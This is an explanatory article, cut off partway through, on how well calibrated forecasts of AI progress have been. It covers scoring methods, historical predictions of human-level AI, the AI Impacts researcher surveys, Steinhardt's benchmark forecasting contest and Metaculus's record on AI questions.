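# How well calibrated have forecasts of AI progress been?

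## How forecasts are scored, and what early predictions of human-level AI showed

Forecasts of AI progress predict what AI systems will be able to do and when. They range from the date of human-level AI, meaning a machine that matches people across the whole range of mental work, to the best score on a single test next June. People were publishing such forecasts before the field had a name. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing expected that by 2000 machines would pass for human 30% of the time in a conversation test. For decades afterwards, most forecasters gave a date and little else. Since about 2016, many forecasters in surveys of AI researchers, on public forecasting sites and in expert panels have given probabilities, which can be compared with what happened.

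In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasting methods for RAND, a US policy research organization, and concluded that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed for calibration. Discussions of the record also tend to conflate whether forecasts leaned in one direction, whether forecasters admitted too little uncertainty, and whether there are enough outcomes to establish either.

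### Scoring a probability

A forecast can be scored only after its question resolves, meaning that a known outcome settles it under rules fixed beforehand. "An AI system will score above 50% on this benchmark by June 30" can resolve, but "AI will transform medicine" can't, because it doesn't specify what outcome would settle it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems.

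A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen, so a single failed 70% forecast is almost no evidence of poor calibration. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. Where it rains three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

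The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes that an event has a 30% chance and states p expects a score of 0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p², which is lowest at p = 0.3.

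Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the usual metrics are counterintuitive, partly because of base rates. If only one event in ten happens, a forecaster who always says 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09 with no insight, while nobody can expect to beat 0.25 on fair coin flips. Scores from different sets of questions are therefore not directly comparable. A good score can also hide bad probabilities, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out. If a forecaster says 95% for events that happen 85% of the time and 5% for events that happen 15% of the time, the Brier score is about 0.14, which looks strong, but the forecaster is wrong three times as often as the stated probabilities imply.

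For quantities, such as a test score or a year, forecasters can give a credible interval, a range they expect to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the outcome. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about two out of twenty 90% intervals should miss.

Suppose eight outcomes fall outside a forecaster's ranges. If four are above and four below, the forecaster is overconfident but not biased, because the ranges are too narrow but not consistently too high or too low. If all eight are above, the forecaster is biased, and moving every range upward might help more than widening it. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* describes overconfidence without bias in one group of AI questions, where forecasters were too sure of themselves and were surprised in both directions.

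### Ten milestones at 30%

Suppose a panel gives each of ten AI milestones a 30% chance of happening within a year, and six happen. The squared error is 0.7², or 0.49, for each of those six and 0.3², or 0.09, for each of the other four. The Brier score is the average of these errors, 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 the panel would have scored by giving every milestone a 50% chance. The panel expected three milestones to happen, so its forecasts were too low. If three had happened, the score would have been 0.21.

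How easily bad luck could explain this result depends on whether the ten outcomes were independent. If they were, a perfectly calibrated panel would see six or more happen only about 5% of the time, which is fair evidence against this one. But suppose all six were caused by one breakthrough in training methods that really did have a 30% chance. Then the six would happen together or not at all, and a perfectly calibrated panel would get a result this bad 30% of the time. In that case, the ten questions amount to only five, because six of them depend on the same breakthrough.

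Metaculus, a site that collects and scores probability forecasts, proposed in 2024 to weight questions because related ones hold less information than the same number of independent ones. A hundred copies of the same question, for example, should count as one. Metaculus also gave the example of 15 questions that each asked whether a different country would confirm infections with a strain of mpox. Either the disease spreads and many countries report it, or it stays contained and most do not, so the set holds more information than one question but less than 15 independent ones. Metaculus gives each question in a group of N logically related questions a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so a group of six counts as 2.4. The site says that weighting other cases requires judgment, and it lists AI progress among the topics on which tournament questions are highly correlated by design.

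Forecasters can also benefit from gambling when questions are correlated. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2023 who faces a batch of questions about US politics in 2025. The forecaster picks a winner for the coming presidential election and answers every question as if that person had won. Half the time, this forecaster gets excellent scores and beats a careful one who gave honest probabilities.

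### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Most of these scoring methods can't be used on forecasts from the field's first sixty years, because so few of those forecasts included probabilities. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to learn from them anyway in *How We're Predicting AI*. They drew on a literature search that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had done for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The search found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 included a timeline for human-level AI.

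Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. For a range, Armstrong used the midpoint; for a year given a 50% likelihood, that year; and for a collection of expert opinions, the median expert. If someone had given a date only for partial or superintelligent AI, Armstrong used it for human-level AI without adjustment. Armstrong also had to decide whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong put the spreadsheet online and encouraged readers to make their own estimates.

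Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor before examining them. Psychologists who study expertise find that experts judge well on repetitive tasks that break into parts and bring quick feedback. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive is a one-off task, and most people who attempt it never get any feedback. Armstrong and Sotala found only one feature on the psychologists' checklist for good expert judgment that clearly favored the predictors, which was that everyone expects some errors.

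They also distinguished grind, the steady effort of many engineers, from insight, the new ideas a problem may require. Progress that depends on grind is fairly predictable, and the standard example is Moore's law, the long exponential growth in transistors per chip. Insight is hard to predict, and they gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then still unproved. Mathematicians seldom predicted when it would be proved. Many AI forecasters argued that human-level AI would come once computers matched the brain's processing power, without showing that no new insight was needed.

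The predicted dates for human-level AI were scattered, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), reported a standard deviation of 26 years, even after excluding dates beyond 2100.

The 2012 paper also tested two popular beliefs about AI predictions. The "Maes-Garreau law" holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected end of life, so the law did not hold. The data gave more support to the joke that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert, and 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones placed AI 16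 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody could tell expert predictions from non-expert ones, or from past failures.

### The spreadsheet error

The comparison of experts with non-experts was based on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, observed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. It had eight columns for how the predictor had arrived at a date, one of them labelled "expert authority". That column was filled in for 62 predictions and blank for 33, which exactly matches the sizes of the paper's two groups. Sotala suggested that this column must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert, and both he and Armstrong agreed that the finding was based on an error.

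The comparison involved two groups. The first included experts who offered only their intuition, along with non-experts who relied on experts. The second included experts who gave a model or an argument, along with most of the non-experts. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, counted as a non-expert, and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert.

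Grace, who worked on the AI Impacts project, did not redo the analysis with a proper classification of experts, but a rougher sorting by field shows differences. The shares in the table are Armstrong's recalculation, published with Grace's correction. The median dates come from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with duplicates and survey results removed, which has 65 predictions instead of 95.

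| Group | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups are very small (the last two have six recent predictions each), but their predictions seem to differ. People working on general AI expected it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. They may know more about it, or people who already expected it soon may have been more likely to enter the field.

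AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a separate flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. By 2012, a 1990 prediction of "ten years" had failed, but one of "thirty years" from the same year had not. Failed predictions therefore include too many with short waits. If they still resemble the whole collection, recent predictors must be giving fewer long waits than earlier ones did, so the resemblance doesn't show that they are repeating old habits. A direct comparison of predictions from before and after 2000 did find similar distributions. The exception was six statements from before 1980, which all gave waits shorter than the median of 30 years, a result that would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

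In the cleaned data, predictions still disagree widely, and the Maes-Garreau law still fails because age and predicted wait are almost entirely uncorrelated. Predictions still cluster around twenty years, but less strongly overall, since the pattern is clear among general-AI researchers and futurists and absent among "everyone else". The cleaned data do not support the claim about experts, but it still circulates because it appears in the abstract of Armstrong and Sotala, which bibliographies continue to reproduce.

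### What a bare date can show

A person who says "2030" may mean that AI is slightly more likely than not by then, or nearly certain. AI Impacts interpreted the statements differently from Armstrong, taking the first year in which each person implied that AI was more likely than not, and the median of the cleaned data moved from 2030 to 2037. Because the implied probabilities depend so much on interpretation, nobody can check whether events given a 70% chance happened 70% of the time. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found the same problem in long-range forecasts on all kinds of subjects, which rarely quantified confidence and were often too vague to judge.

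Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, published in a 1999 book, can be scored for accuracy but not for calibration, because he gave no probabilities. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them. Of the volunteers' verdicts, 42% were true or weakly true, whereas reviews that Kurzweil commissioned credited him with 102 out of 108 or 127 out of 147. A score of 42% may be impressive for bold claims made ten years ahead, but it would show good calibration only if Kurzweil had been about 42% sure of them.

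Disagreement is informative in its own way. When dates lie half a century apart, many of them must be wrong by decades, though AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) adds that the collection as a whole may still be fairly informative. Missed deadlines are the other thing that bare dates can reveal. Muehlhauser (2016) traced several to their original sources:

- I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the most difficult problems of science around 1978. By 1970 the estimate for an "ultraintelligent machine" had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years.
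- Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In context this was milder than it sounds, because Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, is often credited with a bolder prediction that human-level AI would arrive in three to eight years. The prediction comes from a 1970 article by Darrach in *Life* magazine. Minsky denied having said it, and the article makes at least one careless error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

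Good and Simon both predicted human-level AI too early. This is weaker evidence of a general bias toward early dates than it seems, because until human-level AI exists, only predictions that were too early can be shown to be wrong.

The people in the collection were also an unrepresentative sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 cleaned predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists or one series of interviews. People with exciting forecasts are also more likely to publish them. AI Impacts found that surveys tended to give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people.

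The one early survey gave similar results. In 1972 Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The 50 years ended in 2022, so more than half of the answers were too early, but the largest group could still be right. Michie does not seem to have asked how sure they were.

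## Surveys of AI researchers compared with what happened

Unlike Michie in 1972, AI Impacts has asked AI researchers for dates and probabilities together, in four rounds of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The respondent counts below come from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' announcement of the latest results.

| Round | Surveyed group | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Recent authors at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 352 |
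| June to August 2022 | Recent authors at the same two conferences | 738 |
| October 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 |
| December 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues | 1,580 |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that almost all its questions matched those of 2016, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions similarly. The best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other questions cover narrower milestones, and some of the dates forecast for them have now passed.

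### From answers to one curve

Half of the respondents receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and name a year for each. The other half receive three dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and name a probability for each.

According to Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts combined these points into a single forecast by fitting a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

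That date may not match any respondent's answer. If one researcher puts the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90% and another puts it at 10%, the average is 50%, although neither thinks the chance is 50%. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it often can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance by a certain year, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found that better-fitting curves barely change the overall result, but that replacing the average with the median changes it a lot.

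Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents who were asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20 years. Those who were asked how likely HLMI was by given dates gave a median of 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years. The published curve combines both groups' answers.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, compared 32 of the survey's narrower milestones with events up to February 2023. AI Impacts had asked when each task would be feasible, meaning that a well-resourced lab could do it within a year if it chose to, so Levermore allowed a year for the work. A task that was feasible 5.5 years after the survey should have been publicly achieved by 6.5 years after it, when Levermore was writing.

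By this test, ten milestones had happened and 22 had not. Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected about nine to happen, based on the median answers of those who were given probabilities.

To calculate a Brier score, Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last probability whose date had passed. If researchers gave a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten, the forecast counted as 10%. Forecasts below 10% were the exception and went up to 10%. This left 24 milestones at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. The score was 0.19, which Levermore later revised to 0.21. The original analysis also scored some altered versions of the forecasts:

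| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As given | 0.19 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.26 |
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.27 |
| Dates shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

Levermore concluded that the researchers had predicted fairly well both the overall pace and which areas would move first. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than it appears from the table. The shuffled score comes from a single random shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27. Giving every milestone the same probability, the researchers' average of about 29%, would have scored 0.22. However, the rounding probably made the researchers' forecasts somewhat less accurate.

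The researchers' forecasts also erred in both directions, which the close match between nine and ten does not show. Levermore judged that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics.

### Sorting lists and writing Python

Levermore called the verdicts somewhat subjective and gave a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 milestones achieved. Two of the contested milestones involve sorting lists and writing Python code. The survey question on sorting was about a system that learns to sort from examples, so ordinary sorting software, which has existed for decades, doesn't count. It is unclear whether a language model that writes and runs a sorting program would count.

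How much a changed verdict affects the score depends on the forecast. A milestone given a 50% chance adds a squared error of 0.25 whether or not it happened, so a dispute over it can't change the score. A milestone given a 10% chance adds 0.01 if it did not happen and 0.81 if it did. Switching one of these to "happened" raises the average over 32 milestones by 0.025, which takes the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Switching two takes it to 0.24.

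At the top of Levermore's interval, 15 milestones had happened instead of ten. If the researchers had given each of the extra five a 10% chance, their score would be 0.31, which is worse than saying 50% every time, and they would have clearly underestimated progress. So the data fit both a well-calibrated group and one that expected AI to progress too slowly.

Levermore also left out the respondents who were given dates and asked for probabilities, because the earliest date they were asked about was 2026. Their forecasts were often more conservative than those of respondents who were given probabilities and asked for dates. For AI composing a song good enough to reach the top forty, researchers given probabilities forecast a 50% chance within ten years, while those given dates forecast 27.5%. In a sample of ten milestones, Levermore found that the group given dates was more conservative on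 five, the same on three and less conservative on two.

### Milestones from the later surveys

The median forecast for when AI would write simple Python code was about 2027 in the 2022 survey and about 2025 in the 2023 survey. But AI had arguably reached this milestone by 2021, when OpenAI's Codex model was already writing short Python functions from written descriptions. Some respondents may have had a stricter standard in mind, but otherwise they misjudged what AI could already do.

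*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, lists several milestones that researchers gave at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028. The table compares two of them, as well as the Python milestone and one from 2024, with what happened. The dates when the software tasks were achieved are approximate.

| Milestone | Survey | Year of 50% chance | Achieved |
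|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | 2022 | About 2027 | 2021, arguably |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | By 2025 |
| Download and fine-tune a language model unaided | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | By 2025 |
| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 |

If a group is well calibrated, about half of its milestones should arrive before their median dates, so an early arrival is not in itself a forecasting error. The two 2023 milestones depend on the same coding ability, so they are closer to one success than two. The mathematics forecast was much further off.

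### A Millennium Prize problem by 2054

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven mathematical problems, called the Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, before 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem of this kind.

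It took 21 months, until September 8, 2026, when OpenAI published a proof that the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where the smooth solution breaks down (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). An internal AI system produced the proof, and OpenAI released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result as a solution, though a controversial one. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

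AI Impacts published the 2024 survey results in September 2026, the same month as the Navier–Stokes proof.

A median alone doesn't show what chance the researchers gave a solution by 2026, but a simple model gives a rough estimate. If the chance was the same every year and the cumulative chance reached 50% after 29.5 years, the chance within the first 21 months was 1 − 2^(−1.75/29.5), or about 4%. A forecast of 4% for something that happens has a squared error of 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. The researchers may have given the early years more probability than this model does, which would make their error smaller.

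If a well-calibrated group forecasts 32 milestones, about one should arrive in the earliest 4% of its predicted range, so one such surprise doesn't prove poor calibration. This example also stands out because it was the largest miss. It is still evidence that researchers underestimated AI in mathematics.

### Other forecasts of the same event

Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts it surveys repeatedly, how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem. The experts' median probabilities were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30% (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

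These forecasts may score well on a technicality. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (a generalist with an accurate record on earlier questions) and co-author of the LEAP paper, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the question resolves as "yes" only if the Clay Institute recognizes the solution. Under the institute's rules, a proof must be published, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. A proof from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so the question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no". The experts' 10% forecast would then have a squared error of 0.01. If the question had been whether AI would find a proof by 2027, the error would have been 0.81.

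Mayland noticed the rule and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The two later figures were influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Press reports later suggested that it was Navier–Stokes. The reported problem and Hassabis's timing were about right, though OpenAI solved it first.

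Other forecasters also cited Hassabis. Many of those who gave low probabilities pointed to the Clay Institute's rules or to the single solution in 25 years, and some doubted that current AI could produce deep new ideas at all. The panel's medians combine views about AI with views about the rules, so they don't by themselves measure how likely the experts thought a proof was. Todd, who was on the panel, gave 7% by December 2027 and later called the estimate "woefully off".

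Metaculus users were also slow to expect a solution, though few of them made forecasts. The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI working independently and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025, its 14 forecasters gave a median date of December 2033 and a 39% chance of a solution before 2030. By August 2025, the median had moved to August 2035. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, it was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030.

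Two other questions had more forecasters. In late 2024, 225 people gave a 40% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, according to Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*. Another 73 people gave a 1% chance that AI would solve one before July 2025, on clearthis and Caracoa's question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. No AI system had solved one by then.

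Even OpenAI's staff were surprised. On September 1, 2026, they set a new model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown: "We didn't expect it to solve any."

### Thirteen years earlier in fourteen months

The surveys' forecasts for HLMI can't be scored yet, but the median date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the 2023 respondents had seen much more capable language models. AI Impacts also surveyed authors from six venues instead of two, which may explain part of the change.

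A single large revision can be a reasonable response to surprising news. Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest bias, because forecasters who can predict that next year's news will shorten their timelines should shorten them now. The title of AI Impacts' announcement of the 2024 results includes "sooner than we thought", which suggests that the dates moved earlier again.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

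AI Impacts also asked about full automation of labor, the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast in 2023 was 2116, which is 69 years later than the median for HLMI. Sarma and colleagues cite the gap as an example of how strongly wording affects expert surveys.

An occupation is a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. The researchers' answers put it much later. Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 data shows the same pattern across the whole range:

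| Question | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, using the median instead of the average | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's curve for occupations reaches 50% slightly earlier than the published curve. Adamczewski also found that others report the HLMI date far more often than the date for occupations, so readers usually see only the earlier forecast.

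The contradiction is evidence of poor calibration even before the outcomes are known. For 2047, the researchers' curves give a 50% chance of HLMI and a 20% chance (rounded up) of full automation of occupations. Full automation must be at least as likely as HLMI, so the 20% is too low, the 50% is too high, or both. If one figure is right, the other is off by at least 30 percentage points.

The Brier score makes the cost concrete. Compare the researchers' pair of forecasts with a forecaster who gives 35% to both:

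| Outcome by 2047 | Average score for 50% and 20% | Average score for 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither happens | 0.145 | 0.123 |
| Only full automation happens | 0.445 | 0.273 |
| Both happen | 0.445 | 0.423 |

The second forecaster knows no more about AI than the first but scores better in every possible case. The comparison can't show whether 2047 is too early or 2116 is too late.

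## Crowd forecasts: Steinhardt's contest and Metaculus

Researchers can argue about whether an AI system has reached a survey milestone, but a test score leaves less to dispute. In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest to forecast such scores. Forecasters predicted the best published result on four benchmarks as of June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a probability distribution for each date, so Steinhardt could check their uncertainty as well as their best guesses. The four benchmarks were:

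- MATH, a set of school competition problems released that year. The best model solved 6.9% of them, while the computer science students who tried them scored between 40% and 90%.
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level.
- Something Something v2, a test of video recognition.
- Adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a system still recognizes images after someone has altered them to fool it.

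The contest ran on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool spread over the four years. With 60 to 70 participants, that came to about $20 per person for each forecast.

The crowd expected the best MATH score to reach 12.7% by June 2022, 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt, whose group had created MATH, had expected much slower progress and wrote that the crowd's forecast "still just seems wild to me."

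### The first deadline

| Benchmark | Crowd forecast for June 2022 | Best score | Inside the crowd's 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If the four outcomes were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would miss two or more of its 90% intervals about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both depend on language models, and if the crowd always missed both of those intervals or neither, the figure would be about 11%. So the number of misses is only moderate evidence of overconfidence.

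The size of the MATH miss is much stronger evidence. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, noted in 2023 that the forecasters had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely. Three of the four scores also beat the forecast, all except the test of robustness to altered images.

### The width limit and the deadline day

Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, complained about this before any results came in. He later estimated a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have put the MMLU score inside his 90% interval, and thought the same might be true of the crowd's interval.

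The limit doesn't explain the MATH result. Lifland had not used the full width available on that question, and his forecast was even lower than the crowd's. He was 90% sure that the score would have been above his 95th percentile whatever interface he had used.

Timing made a bigger difference. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on technical text, and Google published it on June 30, 2022, the day of the deadline. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) gives the previous record as 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

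The later deadlines don't depend on that day. The crowd's 2021 forecast for June 2023 was 21%, and the best score was 69.6%. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Its members gave only about a 25% chance that this score would be higher than the one Minerva reached in 2022. Their software had no width limit and Steinhardt paid them a high hourly rate, so neither a width limit nor small prizes can explain their low forecast.

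A reader of Steinhardt's results suggested that forecasters should have looked at how quickly scores rose on earlier benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader acknowledged the benefit of hindsight, but such jumps would have justified a much wider distribution for MATH, even if forecasters had not raised their best guess.

### Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023

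After the first deadline, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023 and published them with his reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022). They came out of a one-hour exercise with his research group, which approached MATH in several ways:

- **Trend.** The record had risen by about 2.9 percentage points a month since March 2021. At that pace it would reach 85%, but progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big jump. At 60% of the pace, it would reach 71%.
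- **Known improvements.** The group listed changes that could raise the score, such as a better way to choose among a model's many attempts at a problem. Together these suggested a gain of about 21 points, again to 71%.
- **No progress.** Six record-setting language models had come out since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. At that rate, the chance of a year with none is e^(−1.7), or 18%. Steinhardt put the chance of a year without a major mathematics paper at 33%. Multiplying the two gives 6%, but dry spells in the two areas probably coincide, and new models might not be tested on MATH at all, so he settled on 12%.

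Steinhardt then raised his median slightly, to 73%, because Metaculus users were at 74%.

| Forecaster (mid-2022) | Median for MATH | Median for MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | About 82% |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Best score, June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU score was far outside their range for the second year in a row. This time they could have anticipated it, because Minerva was much better than the MMLU record holder at science and mathematics questions. Steinhardt had calculated that a model combining the two models' strengths would already score 74.2%, above Hypermind's median forecast for a year later.

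Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal first, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with Hypermind last. The middle two places were provisional because the tournament had asked about 2024, not 2023. Steinhardt therefore compared its forecasts with Metaculus's latest ones instead of with real scores. He justified this by arguing that Metaculus had an extra year of information and had just done well.

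Steinhardt warned that his own success covered only two questions. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the outcome only 60% of the time would still see both outcomes fall inside them 36% of the time, so two good results can't rule out serious overconfidence.

The rules for what counted also affected the result. The OpenAI paper that was the source of the 69.6% score included a better method for choosing among a model's answers. This method added about 10 points but used training data that the contest did not allow. If it had been allowed, the score would have been well above Steinhardt's median instead of slightly below it. Steinhardt also judged ambiguous cases himself, which he called "a bit sketchy". Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%, and readers disagreed about whether a model with a calculator should count.

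### MATH in 2025

The 2021 crowd's most ambitious forecast, the one that had surprised Steinhardt, was that the best model would score 52% on MATH by June 2025. Minerva almost reached that score three years early. By 2025, the best models could solve almost all the problems. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public list of its models' test scores, lists 98.2% for o4-mini and 98.1% for o3, both without tools.

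OpenAI tested these models on MATH-500, a smaller set of 500 similar problems. Sampling error on that set is about one percentage point at such high scores, so it can't explain a 46-point gap. A May 2024 version of GPT-4o had already scored 76.6% on the full benchmark.

Metaculus users did much better with an extra year of information. In July 2022 their medians for June 2025 were 88% on MATH and 93% on MMLU. OpenAI's best MMLU score was 93.3%, almost exactly the median forecast. The MATH forecast was too low, implying six times as many errors as o4-mini made. These comparisons are unofficial. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed in June 2025 with 60 forecasters and was still unresolved that October.

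### The dispute over Metaculus's AI record

Two benchmarks are too few to show how well Metaculus users forecast AI in general. The site has many more AI questions, on subjects including company strategy, chip exports and legislation, and publishes two combined forecasts for them. The community prediction is a time-weighted median of users' forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with good records and moves the result toward 0% or 100%, because crowd forecasts tend to be too cautious.

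The first analysis of the AI questions, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (July 2021), found no clear bias and only weak evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. Among 16 questions about quantities, eight outcomes were in the direction of faster or less safe progress than predicted, and eight were in the opposite direction.

In March 2023, another analysis raised a different concern, that the forecasts contained hardly any information. It gave the community prediction an average Brier score of 0.230 on AI questions, compared with 0.151 on all questions. Metaculus's own website showed 0.237 for AI. About 36.5% of the yes-or-no AI questions in the analysis had resolved "yes", so someone who answered 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232, almost the same as the community prediction.

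The analyst also compared scores at different times before the questions resolved:

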